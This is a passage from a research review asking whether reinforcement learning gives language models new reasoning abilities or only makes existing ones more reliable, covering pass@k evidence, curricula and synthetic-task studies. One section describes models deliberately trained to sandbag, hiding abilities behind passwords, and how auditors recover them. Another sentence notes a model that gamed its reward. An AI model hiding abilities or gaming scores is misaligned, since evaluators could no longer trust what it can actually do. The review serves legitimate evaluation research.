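Reach added at most 2.1 points for any model on any of the four test sets. Even that small figure includes some luck, because eight attempts can miss a problem that a model solves now and then. Yang checked 144 physics problems that only the RL model had solved:

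- In a first batch of 121, the base model solved 87 when it got 56 more attempts.
- Another 22 were no longer wins for the RL model alone when both models answered again.
- Nine differed only in the form of the answer, which left three real wins.
- A second batch of 23 problems contained two more.

The study also looked for reasoning steps that only the RL model could produce. On problems where the RL model was right more often, language models reading the responses identified 26 steps that made the difference. All 26 appeared somewhere in the base model's other responses. In 17 cases, the base model had written the step even in a wrong response but hadn't carried it through.

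#### How far the result extends

Reach is defined strictly, so if even one of the base model's eight responses to a problem runs out of tokens, any gain on that problem counts as finishing or reliability. Problems that the base model never got right but sometimes left unfinished account for about a tenth of the gain for most of the RL models, and about a third for those trained under tight limits. Given 64,000 tokens, the base models still solved fewer than half of the problems in this group that the RL models got right. Counting the whole group as unsolved would raise reach to 6.7 points for ProRL v2, a later version of NVIDIA's model. ProRL v2 also had two of the five real physics wins, so very long training may add a little new ability.

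Most of the thinking models used as starting points had already learned from a stronger model's solutions, which also left less to discover through RL. Reach was slightly higher for most models with 7 billion parameters or more, but part of the difference came from the answer checker, which rejected more of the larger models' correct answers because of their form.

Token-level evidence also favours elicitation. Akgül and colleagues built ReasonMaxxer, a method that uses no RL. It samples a few hundred responses from the frozen base model, finds the points where the model was uncertain, and makes the choices that led to right answers more likely there. They report that it matched or exceeded RL-trained models across three model families after training on only tens of problems. It learned only from text the base model had written, so gains of that size on these benchmarks do not require discovering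 new solutions.

### Training designed to add something new

Outcome RL learns nothing from a problem on which every sample fails, so the obvious remedy is to supply what is missing. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, do this in three rounds, each with three steps:

1. Sample each training problem 256 times and sort the problems by how many attempts the model needs for its first success.
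2. Fine-tune on a teacher's solutions to 20 problems, 10 that the model solves only after many attempts and 10 just out of its reach.
3. Run GRPO on a range of difficulty that still includes enough solvable problems to provide rewards.

Across five models and three benchmarks, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary outcome RL lowered it by 0.5. In total, the trained models solved 226 of the 538 problems that the base models had not solved. The same figures imply that the trained models failed on 38 problems that the base models had solved.

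But the base scores are suspiciously low. Qwen3-8B gets 20.3% on MATH-500 with one attempt here, while Zuo and colleagues measured 82.3% before applying TTRL. On AIME 2024, it solves 23.3% of the problems when given 256 attempts at each, less than the 26.9% that Zuo and colleagues report for an average single attempt. Unfinished responses or badly formatted answers could explain such low scores, and training that fixed these faults could seem to expand the model's ability. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the published count of 86 unsolved problems also disagrees with the benchmark scores, which imply 53.

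Even if the expansion is real, the new material came from the teacher. This agrees with Yue and colleagues' finding that a stronger model's solutions can extend what a model solves, but it does not show that RL finds such solutions by itself. Yang tried a similar remedy on a small scale, giving an 8-billion-parameter model the physical set-up of hard problems in five ways, including hints and full teacher solutions. Four did not clearly beat plain RL on new problems. In the fifth, the model learned to game the score for its set-up, so Yang could not measure the effect.

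#### When the pretraining content is known

Nobody can list everything in the pretraining text of a released model, so a solution that looks new may have appeared in that text. Charlie Zhang, Graham Neubig and Xiang Yue avoid this problem in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL* (2025) by training models on synthetic problems. They build each problem from a known set of basic operations and control which combinations and settings appear at each stage of training. A program can parse every reasoning step, so they can also check how the model reached its answer.

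In these experiments, RL produced genuine gains only on problems that were difficult but not out of the model's reach. Reasoning carried over to a rare setting only if pretraining had included at least a little of that setting. The experiments also tested mid-training, a stage of training on more targeted text between pretraining and RL. With the same total compute, mid-training followed by RL beat RL alone by 10.8% on the hardest unfamiliar problems.

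This explains some of the disagreement. If pretraining has already covered a task well, RL can only make the model more reliable. If pretraining has left out a necessary ingredient, RL has no successful attempts to reward. In the intermediate case, the model knows each operation but almost never combines enough of them, and RL can extend what it solves. Researchers can easily construct synthetic tasks that fit this intermediate case, but it is unknown how many competition mathematics problems fit it for a given released model.

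*Where RL Breaks* (2026) applies the same reasoning to ordinary training text. The method finds phrases in a model's post-RL responses that predict failure, retrieves related passages from the pretraining text, trains on those passages and runs RL again. A control run uses neutral phrases to retrieve passages, which separates the effect of the missing content from that of extra training.

### Abilities that researchers have hidden on purpose

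A base model that fails every attempt at a task may still have the ability to do it. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning models to imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. The models performed at full strength with the password, so the researchers knew what ability there was to recover.

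A few good demonstrations were often enough to fully recover a locked ability without the password. Training on one locked skill could also unlock others, even some locked with different passwords. When the researchers could grade answers but had no demonstrations, RL still often worked. Poor demonstrations made recovery less reliable, which matters if a model's hidden ability exceeds that of the people writing the demonstrations.

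These experiments expose a weakness in the large-k test. Without its password, a locked model could fail hundreds of attempts, and training that unlocked it would count as adding a new ability. The test measures what a model produces under particular prompts, so failure at large k cannot prove that the model lacks the underlying knowledge.

For the same reason, developers testing whether a model can do something dangerous should not rely on prompting alone. In *The Elicitation Game*, Felix Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) built models whose abilities were locked more robustly. Prompting recovered the hidden ability on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning recovered it on a programming task. They recommend fine-tuning whenever evaluators have the access it requires.

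A higher score after fine-tuning does not prove that a model had been hiding an ability. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Jordan Taylor and colleagues had one team train models to underperform and another team try to identify them. Training on a single correct demonstration restored the underperforming models' scores, but it sometimes also raised the scores of models that had not been trained to underperform. Underperformance that researchers train into a model may also be easier to undo than whatever keeps an ordinary pretrained model from using the abilities it has.

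### Evidence on self-rewards

Nearly all the large-k evidence above concerns outcome RL. The main results for LaTRO, TTRL and Intuitor measure single responses or votes, which cannot show whether a model solves anything new. Song and colleagues found that pass@k fell at large k when models trained repeatedly on their own filtered answers. Hwang and Hwang evaluated majority-vote training at up to 32 attempts per problem and found that pass@32 was much higher with an exploration bonus than without one. Neither result shows that a self-reward adds new abilities.

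The sharpening account gives a reason to expect losses. In the earlier ten-question example, the right answer started with a probability of 0.20 on the questions where a wrong answer was most likely. Three rounds of idealised majority-vote training reduced that to about 0.02, which would lower the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts from 97% to about 30%. Updates from other questions can counteract this. Wilson and colleagues found that some wrong majority answers became right after training, but those right answers may already have been among the model's samples.

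Likelihood rewards could in principle do better by strengthening partial progress on problems where outcome RL gets no signal. To test this convincingly, researchers would need to train separate copies of one base model on the same questions, using a likelihood reward, a majority-vote reward and outcome RL. They would then draw at least 256 samples per problem from each copy on new problems, with a high token limit.

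### Frontier systems

Understanding AI reported in "An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem" (November 2026) that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude on November 20, 2026. Results on models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters are weak evidence about whether RL gave such a system new abilities. Frontier systems have had much more pretraining, which may give RL more partial skills to combine. RL on long tasks with tools also offers more chances to discover something than RL on short mathematics problems with one answer to check. The small-model studies give mixed evidence on the effect of scale, since reach was slightly higher for larger models but part of that difference came from grading.

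The proof does not show whether RL created a new ability either, because a theorem can be new to mathematics without requiring one. Testing this would require comparing the model with its pretrained-only version, using the same tools and a similar number of attempts, and outside researchers do not have access to such a comparison. People also contributed to the proof. In "Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis" (November 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge as saying that he guided the approach until Claude outpaced him near the end.

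Very long tasks also make it harder to distinguish a new ability from one the base model already had. Suppose a proof takes 100 steps, and a base model gets each one right 90% of the time. It completes the proof about once in 38,000 attempts, so 256 attempts would almost certainly all fail. If training raises the success rate on each step to 99%, the model completes the proof 37% of the time. The base model could already do every step, but the large-k test would count the proof as a problem only the trained model can solve.
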